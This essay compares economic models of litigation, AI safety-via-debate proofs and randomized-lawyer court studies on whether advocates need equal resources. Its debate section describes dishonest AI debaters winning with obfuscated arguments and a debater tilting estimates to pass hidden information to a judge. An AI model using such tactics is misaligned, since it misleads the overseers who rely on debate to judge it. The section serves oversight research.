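Inequality does the most damage at intermediate values of *m*. It does little harm when *m* is 1.5, because the court isn't very accurate even when the advocates are equal. When *m* is 20, the side that is right usually wins even against a much larger effort. The table suggests that rough parity is nearly as good as exact parity. When *m* is 4, shrinking a fourfold gap to a twofold one recovers almost three quarters of the lost accuracy.

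### What drives these numbers

Only the ratio of efforts matters in the formula. Two parties who each spend £300 get the same accuracy as two who each spend £300,000. This result reflects the bias-cancelling argument alone. The formula can account for the division-of-labour argument only through *m*, which may be close to 1 when neither side can afford to investigate.

Levelling down can therefore reduce accuracy. If a spending limit equalises effort but also reduces the evidence so much that *m* falls from 4 to 1.5, accuracy is 60 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in the unequal contest. In this example, levelling down helps only if *m* stays above about 2.6, and Agmon's floor on resources could keep it there.

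The result also depends on spending being unrelated to merit. If *m* is again 4 and the richer side makes four times the effort, the unequal contest is more accurate than parity once the richer side is right in more than 68 per cent of cases. A bank that sues only over clear debts could easily exceed that figure, and a lopsided contest would then usually produce the right winner. But a contest that rewards effort would also favour a bank with doubtful claims, which this argument does not justify.

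Another assumption is that persuasion rises in proportion to effort. If fourfold effort were only twice as persuasive, because the fourth expert adds less than the first, average accuracy would be 78 per cent instead of 72. If it were sixteen times as persuasive, because a dominant advocate can overwhelm the other side, accuracy would be 59 per cent. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) finds more generally that achieving justice depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. It defines an outcome as just when the plaintiff's relative success matches the defendant's true degree of fault.

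Real judges sometimes discount a polished argument because an expensive lawyer made it, as Judge Martens expected them to in *Dombo*. The formula does not account for this.

### Cheaper argument means more argument

So far the effort levels have been given, but parties choose them. Suppose that winning is worth the same amount *V* to both sides, that each unit of effort costs the right side *c* and the wrong side *d*, and that each side chooses its effort while taking the other's as fixed. A party keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For the right side, that happens when

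*Vmy* / (*mx* + *y*)² = *c*

and for the wrong side when

*Vmx* / (*mx* + *y*)² = *d*.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x*/*y* = *d*/*c*. The ratio of efforts is the inverse of the ratio of costs, and the merit advantage drops out. So if one side produces arguments at a quarter of the other's cost, it produces four times as many, and accuracy falls to 72 per cent, as in the earlier example. The side making claims has this kind of advantage if they cost more to answer than to make.

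Both sides spend the same amount of money. In a £10,000 dispute with *m* at 4 and equal costs, each spends £1,600. If the wrong side has a fourfold cost advantage, each spends £2,500, and the party in the right wins only half the time. Under a Wertheimer-style limit of £1,000 each, the wrong side could still buy four times as much effort. To level this contest, a court would have to limit the effort itself, for instance by capping pages or witnesses.

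The calculation assumes that both sides can pay for the effort they would choose. Steel and Morris couldn't, so the gap in their case reflected their lack of money as well as higher costs. Unequal stakes have the same effect as unequal costs. A company whose reputation in every future case is at stake may value a win four times as much as its opponent does, and it will then make four times the effort even if their lawyers charge the same rates.

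### Naive juries

The contest formula can be derived from a more realistic account of evidence. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a jury that treats the evidence in court as a random sample, although each side has paid to produce it and shows only a selection. The jury also starts out biased, but it still reaches the decision that full information would support, provided that both litigants choose to produce evidence.

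In a made-up example, a claimant says that a type of brake pad fails under load, and 60 per cent of the pads do fail. Each test costs the same for both sides. The claimant shows the jury only failures, and the manufacturer shows only passes. Since 60 per cent of tests produce a failure and 40 per cent produce a pass, a pass costs 1.5 times as much to obtain, on average, as a failure. If the award is proportional to the share of failures the jury sees, the cost rule above leads the two sides to show three failures for every two passes. The jury takes the share of failures at face value and arrives at 60 per cent, the correct figure. The claimant has a merit advantage of 1.5 because the true failure rate makes failures cheaper to obtain than passes.

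Juror bias doesn't necessarily ruin this result. Suppose the jurors start out as sympathetic to the manufacturer as if they had already seen ten passes. The manufacturer then does best by showing ten fewer, and the total is the same. This correction fails if the jurors are so sympathetic that the manufacturer has no reason to show any passes, because it can't show fewer than zero.

In the example, the relevant equality is in costs and stakes. If the manufacturer can run tests at a quarter of the claimant's cost, about 27 per cent of the results the jury sees are failures, instead of 60 per cent. If the claimant has the same cost advantage, the figure is about 86 per cent. A naive jury cannot tell that one side's evidence cost less.

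*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two kinds of court. In the adversarial court, the judge sees only each side's most favourable piece of evidence and bases an estimate on the difference between the two. The inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. Neither system always does better.

A large advantage in searching is worth less than it sounds when each side presents only the best item it finds. In the van example, suppose the true repair cost is £10,000 and honest experts give estimates spread evenly between £8,000 and £12,000. The owner consults nine experts and presents the highest estimate, which averages £11,600. If the other driver also consults nine, his lowest estimate averages £8,400, and the midpoint is right on average. If he can afford only one, the midpoint is about £800 too high on average, and with three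 it is £300 too high. If the owner consults 99 experts, eleven times as many as the other driver's nine, the error is only about £180. In this setting, giving both sides sufficient resources achieves most of what parity would, because nobody can find an honest estimate above £12,000.

*Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification* models two partisan experts, each of whom produces good evidence when some exists for his side and manufactures worthless evidence when it doesn't. The judge sometimes mistakes one kind for the other. But one of the two experts always produces whatever good evidence is available, and in equilibrium the quality of the experts has no effect on the verdict. The experts don't have to be equally talented for this to work, but both have to be able to find the good evidence.

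A court can also be biased when the parties are equal. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) find in *Adversarial Decision Making* that when parties offer rival interpretations of the same evidence, decisions lean towards the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. An extreme interpretation wins less often, but the party gains more when it does. The bias disappears as the court gets better at telling likely interpretations from unlikely ones, or as evidence accumulates.

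### Judges who interpret silence

A sophisticated judge may not need an opposing advocate. Suppose a haulage company has a record of its lorry's speed before a crash with another driver, and the judge knows the record exists. It shows 30, 40, 50 or 60 miles an hour, and the company can withhold it but can't alter it. If it shows 30, the company produces it. The judge therefore takes silence to mean at least 40, so a company with a record of 40 produces it too, to avoid looking worse. The same reasoning applies at 50. Only a company whose record shows 60 gains nothing from producing it, so the judge treats silence as 60 and learns the speed in every case without help from the other driver's lawyer.

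In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary for bringing out the relevant information if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the judge is naive or poorly informed, competition generally doesn't guarantee that all the relevant information comes out. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because a fact that hurts one party helps the other, who will produce it.

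That last result requires both parties to have the fact. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most models with several informed parties give them identical information. The parties can differ in budget and eloquence, since handing over a speed record takes little of either, but they must have equal access to the record. If only the haulage company has it and the judge infers nothing from silence, the company can win by withholding it.

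Scepticism also weakens when the judge isn't sure that the evidence exists. McDonald's told Steel and Morris that it had no investigators' notes, and without proof to the contrary a court can't treat a missing document as a damaging one. Suppose the judge initially thinks the haulage company is as likely to be at fault as not, and that it has a conclusive record with probability *p*, which it will produce only if the record clears it. After silence, the probability that the company is at fault is 1/(2 − *p*), which is 91 per cent if *p* is 90 per cent but only 56 per cent if *p* is 20 per cent. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that silence counts more heavily against a party who is more likely to have had evidence. So a judge who knows that the parties have unequal access to evidence can partly allow for it.

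### The burden of proof as a substitute for parity

Courts use the burden of proof to decide who loses if nobody proves anything. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. The adversarial procedure does strictly better because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof to draw as much information as possible from the parties' submissions.

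An example shows why the burden should usually fall on the better-informed side. Suppose a haulage company and a van owner dispute who caused a crash, and one document would settle the question. Each party is equally likely to be in the right. The company finds the document in 90 per cent of cases and the van owner, searching independently, in 10 per cent. Each produces it only if it helps its own case.

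If the company loses whenever neither side produces the document, the van owner wins every case she deserves to win and the company wins 90 per cent of those it deserves to win, so accuracy is 95 per cent. If the van owner loses by default instead, the company wins every case it deserves to win, but she wins only 10 per cent of hers, and accuracy is 55 per cent. When each side finds the document half the time, accuracy is 75 per cent whichever side loses by default. An investigating judge who finds the document half the time and otherwise guesses is also right in 75 per cent of cases.

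In general, accuracy here is (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the chance that the party with the burden finds the document, and the other party's access doesn't matter. Accuracy is therefore 95 per cent when access is unequal and the burden is on the party with better access, but 75 per cent when the same total access is split equally. The unequal arrangement also ensures that the weaker side never loses a case it should win. This fits a finding in a 1996 working paper under the same title, where Shin traces the advantage of the adversarial procedure to increasing returns from improving one party's information.

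The substitute is strong, but it requires the judge to know which side is better informed, and a mistake loses 40 percentage points in the example. The law often fixes the burden of proof in advance instead. English libel law put it on Steel and Morris even for claims about McDonald's own restaurants and suppliers, where the company had far better access to the evidence. The rule may have had other purposes, such as protecting reputations, but on these assumptions it put the burden on the wrong party. The substitute also works less well when the key evidence is an opinion that both sides can buy rather than a document that one of them holds.

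A burden of proof can also create the inequality that justifies it. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a plaintiff and a defendant who start with no private information and face identical costs of searching for evidence. If the judge will rule against the plaintiff when neither party submits anything, the plaintiff searches harder than the defendant despite the equal costs. In the paper's numerical example, the plaintiff finds the evidence 86 per cent of the time and the defendant 50 per cent. The plaintiff's silence is therefore more suspicious than the defendant's, so the judge is right to rule against the plaintiff when both are silent.

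When the defendant searches harder, the plaintiff searches less, but when the plaintiff searches harder, the defendant does too. Fluet and Lanzi compare this with Avery Katz's 1988 contest model, in which the underdog spends less when the favourite spends more, but the favourite spends more when the underdog does. Giving money to the underdog may therefore do less to equalise the two sides, since the favourite may respond by spending more.

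### When presenting evidence costs money

In the simplest disclosure models, handing over evidence costs nothing. In court, someone has to find, sort and redact the documents, and Kartik and colleagues show that such costs can make adding an opponent harmful rather than helpful.

Suppose an advocate holds evidence that is only just worth the cost of presenting. Without an opponent, he presents it, because otherwise the judge would think his case is weaker than it is. If an opponent may also bring evidence, he expects hers, on average, to move the judge closer to what he believes is true. He then loses less by staying silent, so he discloses less. The judge gains whatever the opponent brings but loses some of what the first advocate would have shown. The judge can end up worse off even when the two advocates want opposite things, and Kartik and colleagues present this as a qualification of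 Shin's case for adversarial procedure.

They also find that a judge who hears two parties can be worse off when presenting evidence becomes cheaper or when one party becomes more likely to have evidence. Either change would help a judge who heard only one party. So a subsidy that improves the weaker advocate's evidence won't necessarily make the court better informed.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than presenting it. In January 2015 the American road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When such penalties are large enough, each party's disclosure encourages the other's, and adding a party always helps the judge. Penalizing concealment may therefore work better than giving the weaker side a larger budget, at least where the withheld evidence is likely to come to light.

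Emons and Fluet (2016) reach a similar result about costly reporting. They find that opposed parties typically don't reveal everything, and that a judge may get a better outcome by barring one of them from reporting. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* adds that a decision maker may prefer a single biased expert even when one with the opposite bias is available, contrary to the usual view that more opposed voices help. These results show that two well-matched advocates can inform a judge less well than one, though they don't make one-sided hearings a good general rule.

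### Cross-examination without an answer

Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination can make decisions worse, even though it seems to help a party who has less evidence by letting that party test the other side's witnesses instead of finding its own.

In one model, the evidence consists of one or two items. One is informative but fallible, and the other, when it exists, settles the question. A plaintiff who finds both may show only the fallible one if the decisive one would defeat the claim. The defendant's lawyer then questions the plaintiff to suggest that evidence is missing. The questioning is imperfect, so honest plaintiffs sometimes fail it.

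The defendant's lawyer chooses the questions that make the plaintiff fail as often as possible while keeping a failure just convincing enough for the judge to rule against the claim. A plaintiff who fails is then exactly as likely to be right as wrong. Ruling against such plaintiffs creates as many errors as it corrects, so the questioning doesn't make rulings more accurate. But it makes both sides search less for evidence, because the plaintiff expects to win less often after finding it and the defendant can rely on questioning instead of looking for a reply.

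Letting the plaintiff's lawyer question the witness again, known as *redirect* or re-examination, repairs much of the damage, because the lawyer can ask the question that the cross-examiner deliberately avoided.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
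| Cross-examination and redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

The judge would be right 85 per cent of the time with direct access to the evidence. In a second example, questioning more easily makes a plaintiff look dishonest. Accuracy there is 71.7 per cent with cross-examination alone and 76.0 per cent with redirect added, so even the full procedure is slightly less accurate than no examination. Cross-examination alone still lowers accuracy in a variant where the defence lawyer never attacks a plaintiff known to have hidden nothing.

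Fluet and Lanzi assume that both examiners face the same limits on what questioning can reveal. They don't model a weak re-examiner facing a strong cross-examiner, but cross-examination without redirect is close to the extreme case of that mismatch. A litigant without a lawyer may have a formal right to correct the impression left by a hostile cross-examination but not know which question to ask.

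The judge could ask that question instead. In the model, a neutral judge with access to the same questions extracts the same information as the two opposed lawyers together. This supports the sort of help that Mr Justice Bell gave Steel and Morris when he rephrased their questions, and it weakens Agmon's objection to judges who step outside the passive role. But a judge can only question the witnesses who are in court, so the judge's questions can't replace an engineer's evidence if the van owner never found an engineer.

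## Proofs about debates in which one side has more computing power

In the economists' models, advocates differ in the evidence they can find or afford to present. AI debate researchers have mostly studied a different inequality, in which both debaters have the same evidence but one can do far more calculation with it. They have proved conditions under which the honest debater can still win, and these depend heavily on the rules of the debate.

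### Narrowing a long claim to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way of training AI systems. Each debater states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Unlike barristers, the debaters choose what to argue for and may defend the same answer. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

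A small example shows why that might be so. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all 16. Under the rules, Alice must say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits that count in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

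| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. A range of about a million numbers would take only 20 rounds. If Alice had told the truth at every step, Bob would have had no false count to pick and could not have won.

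Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the computing resources they need, can measure how far this narrowing can go. A *polynomial-time* judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the power is three, a question 100 symbols long takes about a million steps. A method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps for the same question would take too long to be practical. Working alone, a polynomial-time judge can decide the problems in the class P. If an adviser supplies a proof to check, the judge can also confirm answers to problems in the class NP. *PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting primes and finding perfect play in many board games.

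Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer, provided the debaters play optimally. The proof uses a known result that one can write every such problem in the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

where *q* is the question, *H* is the judge and each *x* is a statement by one of the debaters. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. If the formula is true, Alice can force a win. If it is false, Bob can. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", since they don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

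### What the theorem needs from the debaters

The formula sets a level of ability that a debater must reach, without comparing Alice's ability with Bob's. The debater who is right has to find a winning statement at every turn, and one who does so wins however well the other plays. This level is extremely high, and both debaters have to reach it because nobody knows beforehand which of them will be right.

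Parity matters when debaters fall short of perfect play. Suppose Alice can count the primes in huge ranges and Bob can't. She overstates a total by one. Each time the range is split in half, she includes the extra prime in one half's count, and Bob has to guess which. Over a million numbers he must guess correctly about 20 times in a row, a chance of about one in a million. Irving and colleagues say that the debaters should be "approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute.

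Parity of this kind is far easier to achieve in AI debate than in court, since a developer can run the same model on both sides. The debater who speaks first may still have an advantage or disadvantage. Irving and colleagues suggest letting both speak at once, holding the debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side extra points, as in Go, where the player who moves second receives them.

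### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which giving debaters equal ability doesn't solve. In debates they ran between people about physics questions, the dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

One example is a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice claims anyway that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Alice can make the claims without knowing which is false. Doubling both debaters' computing power would keep them equal, but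 neither could factor the number.

Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. If the judge accepts every long argument in which nobody finds a mistake, obfuscated lies win, but rejecting all such arguments would make the true ones lose too. Spot checks help little, since checking ten steps out of 1,000 at random misses a single flaw 99 per cent of the time. A judge might see through the example about primes, because factoring is famously hard and Alice's argument is of a suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano found no such warning sign in the physics arguments.

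*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an imbalance in which a dishonest debater can produce an argument in polynomial time that an honest debater needs exponential time to refute. In the contest formula from the economic models, this would be a merit advantage below 1, so the correct side would have the harder case to argue.

### Writing out every step

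The protocol in that paper, *doubly-efficient debate*, avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a human to check. Bob reads it and points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

If Alice is lying, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by checking them in order. Alice can't prevent this even with far more computing power, because computing can't make a false step true. If Alice is honest, Bob has no false step to point to, however powerful he is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time of the order of *T* log *T*, not much more than the computation itself takes, and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time. The number of questions that go to a human doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so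 an AI system could draft an enormous contract and get feedback from a person who had read only a few disputed sentences.

People don't always agree on whether a step is right, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn that leaves out any study with a clear flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The honest debater wins at least 60 per cent of the time under these rules. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result would raise that to about 98 per cent.

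How close is close enough depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in human opinion. If *K* is 1, a shift of one percentage point in the raters' answers moves the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Even then, the paper's formula requires roughly 20 million human judgements on the disputed step, more than any laboratory could collect for one debate. For a fixed *K*, that number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But it grows with the square of *K*, and when tiny shifts add up along the way, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol saves no human effort.

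Writing everything out also takes a lot of computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may have a short argument that only another AI can follow, while the version a human could check is too long for any AI to produce.

Still, this is the clearest case in which the design of a procedure replaces parity. Bob can be much weaker than Alice as long as he can read the whole argument and recognise a false step. He needs enough ability to do this rather than ability equal to Alice's, and the amount he needs grows with the length of the argument. Complexity theory treats a polynomial amount of work as manageable, but that work can still exhaust people, as the 40,000 pages in the McDonald's trial exhausted Steel and Morris.

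### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments too long to write out and changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones for Bob to estimate, and they repeat this until a human can judge what is left.

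When Bob's new figures conflict with his earlier ones, or his last figure conflicts with the human's judgement, Alice earns points if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses points if she named the wrong direction.

Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Under the older rules Alice won if nobody could find the flaw, but now she has to find a mistake in Bob's figures, and she loses because she can't. This works like Shin's burden of proof, with the burden on the debater who chose how to build the argument.

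Unfortunately, Bob can use the same figures to defeat an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob can still say that one is false, giving each a 99% chance of being true. Each figure is off by only one point, but together they imply that the conclusion is false.

The protocol therefore accepts a true argument only if it is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In the chain of 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If 40 out of 60 studies do, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so Bob can deny the claim outright only by doubting each of the 40 by an average of 25 percentage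 points. Alice can then pick a sound study and earn a lot. In this example, ρ is 4.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. In the corrected version of July 2026, an honest prover comes out ahead against an estimator of any size if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and has a stable argument. An honest estimator, however, needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, so parity isn't quite enough for him.

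Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, which is accurate only if each claim splits into very few subclaims. Their upper limit on the estimator's work includes the factor 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The limit covers every strategy the prover might use, and many, including the one with a single false subclaim among 100, take much less work to answer. But a cautious designer would still give the estimator the larger model.

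The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. The construction in the proof repeatedly uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A prover earns more over many questions by answering correctly, but the judge may still favour the wrong debater on a particular question. That may be acceptable for training a model, which learns from many debates, but less so for a litigant, who usually has only one case.

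True arguments that have no stable form lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and reserve debate for claims about messier evidence.

### Less reading for the judge, or no opponent at all

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate Query Complexity* is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Suppose Alice writes out a computation with a million simple steps and Bob names one of them. The judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob named, then three more for its result and its two inputs. More generally, if a debate of polynomial length can decide a problem, some debate can decide it while the judge reads a number of bits that grows only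 logarithmically with the question's length.

The theorem assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so we can learn little from it about parity. But it does distinguish the danger of flooding the judge from that of flooding the opponent. A gigantic transcript need not overwhelm the judge if the opponent can find the faulty line, but the opponent must still cope with the volume.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single prover, with no opponent, convinces a judge about a computation that relies on human judgement. The 2023 paper used two competing debaters because the best-known theorems about single provers fail for computations of this kind. Where a single-prover protocol works, parity between advocates is not an issue.

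### Persuasion, biased judges and hidden evidence

The judge in these proofs is a procedure that reads the disputed step and assesses it correctly, or at least as a typical group of people would. A dishonest debater may send any message, however persuasive, but the judge responds only to the step. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that an honest debater can withstand a more persuasive opponent when the judge can be charmed or confused.

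The 2018 theorem also lets us choose the judge to suit the problem. With a fixed human judge, optimal play produces whatever answer that person rewards, which may be false. Irving and colleagues worry that Alice may open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that Bob's best reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

The 2023 protocol can handle random disagreement among human raters, but systematic mistakes are an open problem both there and in prover-estimator debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and others in which such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win and diverse juries may reduce the risk. The proofs also assume that the judge checks the arguments, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky,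 Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that some AI judges summarised a critic's objections as testimony instead of checking them.

A debater can also influence a judge without changing the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for some other purpose. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probability estimates, so she can tilt neutral estimates slightly in one direction to pass the judge information about an unrelated question and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose testing for a persistent tilt over several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work.

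Finally, all the debate protocols above assume that both debaters have equal access to the evidence. Both see the same question, and where the answer depends on human judgement, both can predict that judgement well. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. When McDonald's denied that its investigators' notes existed, its argument had only one step, and breaking that step into smaller ones would not have shown two people who had never seen the notes that the denial was false.

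## Court studies that assign lawyers at random

The economic models and the debate proofs describe imagined advocates. To learn how much a better lawyer changes the result in a real court, researchers have to compare similar cases handled by different lawyers, which is difficult because clients and lawyers usually choose each other.

Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, explain how this choice distorts comparisons. Clients look for the best lawyer they can afford, and lawyers look for the strongest cases. If a famous lawyer wins 80 per cent of her trials and an obscure one wins 50 per cent, the famous lawyer may be more skilled or only more selective about cases. The bias can also run the other way, since a lawyer known for winning difficult cases will attract more of them and lose many. Adjusting for facts in the court file, such as the charge and the defendant's age, removes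 only part of the bias, because the file doesn't record how convincing the witnesses are.

If a clerk assigns lawyers by lottery or strict rotation, each lawyer gets roughly the same mix of strong and weak cases, so a large difference in their results must come from the lawyers.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared Philadelphia defendants first assigned a public defender with those first assigned another lawyer, and found that 1.3 per cent of each group were sentenced to death. Yet by 2012 no one whom the city's public defenders represented at trial had received a death sentence, while more than 74 clients of other lawyers had received one since 1994. The few defendants who started with a public defender and were sentenced to death had presumably changed lawyers before trial, so the public defenders' trial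 record proves much less than it seems to. Death sentences are so rare, however, that the comparison by first assignment could hide a large effect in either direction.

Since April 1993, Philadelphia has sent every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of salaried public defenders. Judges appoint private lawyers for the others. Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

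The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and a limited fund of their own for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, plus up to $400 a day in court, and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. In federal murder cases that could have carried the death penalty but in which prosecutors had no authority to seek it, the median preparation time was 436 hours. A lawyer who spent that long preparing would earn less than $5 an hour from the $2,000 fee.

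Many defendants changed lawyers after the initial assignment. Some hired their own, and the public defenders had to give up cases in which they had previously represented an important witness. By the formal arraignment, only 59.2 per cent of the defendants assigned to the public defenders still had them, and 15.5 per cent of the others had moved to the public defenders.

Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as first assigned and scaled up the difference. Of the defendants assigned to appointed lawyers, 26.2 per cent received life sentences, compared with 19.5 per cent of those assigned to public defenders. The share who actually had a public defender differed by 43.7 points between the two groups. Dividing the 6.7-point gap in life sentences by 0.437 gives a reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence for defendants whose lawyer depended on the rotation. After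 adjusting for differences between defendants, Anderson and Heaton put the reduction at 16 points, or 62 per cent.

They also ran the sort of regression that earlier researchers had used, which adjusts for recorded differences but ignores why defendants switched lawyers.

| Effect of having a public defender | Ordinary regression | Using the random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a murder conviction | 1 point higher | 11 points lower |
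| Chance of a life sentence | 5 points lower | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 0.7 years shorter | 2.6 years shorter |

The ordinary method missed most of the effect, and in another city it might exaggerate it. The result for murder convictions is the weakest of the three from random assignment. It is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, while the other two remain significant.

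About 80 per cent of defendants were convicted of at least one charge, whether they had a public defender or an appointed lawyer. But having a public defender raised the chance of a guilty plea by 21 percentage points. Anderson and Heaton interpret this to mean that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, while appointed lawyers took similar clients to trial and lost. Their interviews with judges and lawyers suggested that the appointed lawyers prepared less. So part of the public defenders' advantage probably came from knowing when to bargain with the prosecutor, which the models of a judge weighing two arguments leave out.

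Anderson and Heaton call the lawyer's effect "noise", because a defendant's punishment should depend on what he did and not on who defended him. They could not measure accuracy, since nobody had an independent record of who was guilty of what. But random assignment still makes it possible to calculate a minimum number of mistakes, because the two groups should contain nearly the same share of people who deserved a life sentence. If that share was 26.2 per cent, the courts may have been right about everyone assigned to an appointed lawyer, but then they were wrong about at least 6.7 per cent of the other group. If it was 19.5 per cent, the errors were instead among the defendants with appointed lawyers.

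More generally, if a share *q* of each group deserves an outcome and shares *a* and *b* receive it, the error rates are at least |*a* − *q*| and |*b* − *q*|, so their sum is at least |*a* − *b*|, whatever *q* is. If lawyers affect outcomes, then the courts must make mistakes, but the effect doesn't show whether better lawyers reduce or increase them. This lower bound assumes that the lawyer doesn't change what the client deserves, which is debatable here because many people think defendants who plead guilty deserve some leniency.

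It is also hard to tell whether parity or sufficiency produced the gains. The public defenders faced the same prosecutors as the appointed lawyers, so a better defence also meant a smaller gap between the sides. The low fees suggest that many appointed lawyers fell below an adequate level, which would favour sufficiency. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the prosecution's resources as well. The other studies described here have the same limitation because they compare lawyers on only one side.

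Federal courts pay appointed private lawyers by the hour. Radha Iyengar, an economist, also used random assignment and found that federal public defenders reduced expected sentences by 16 per cent compared with these lawyers. In Philadelphia, Anderson and Heaton found a 31 per cent reduction in average sentence length. They suggest that flat fees may explain the larger effect, though lawyers may also matter more in murder cases than in less serious ones.

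### Comparing co-defendants

When police charge several people with the same crime, the public defender's office can represent only one of them, because their interests may conflict. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compares co-defendants in San Francisco who had different types of lawyer. He argues that the assignment of the public defender among them is "plausibly as good as random". Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22 per cent and the length of prison sentences by 10 per cent.

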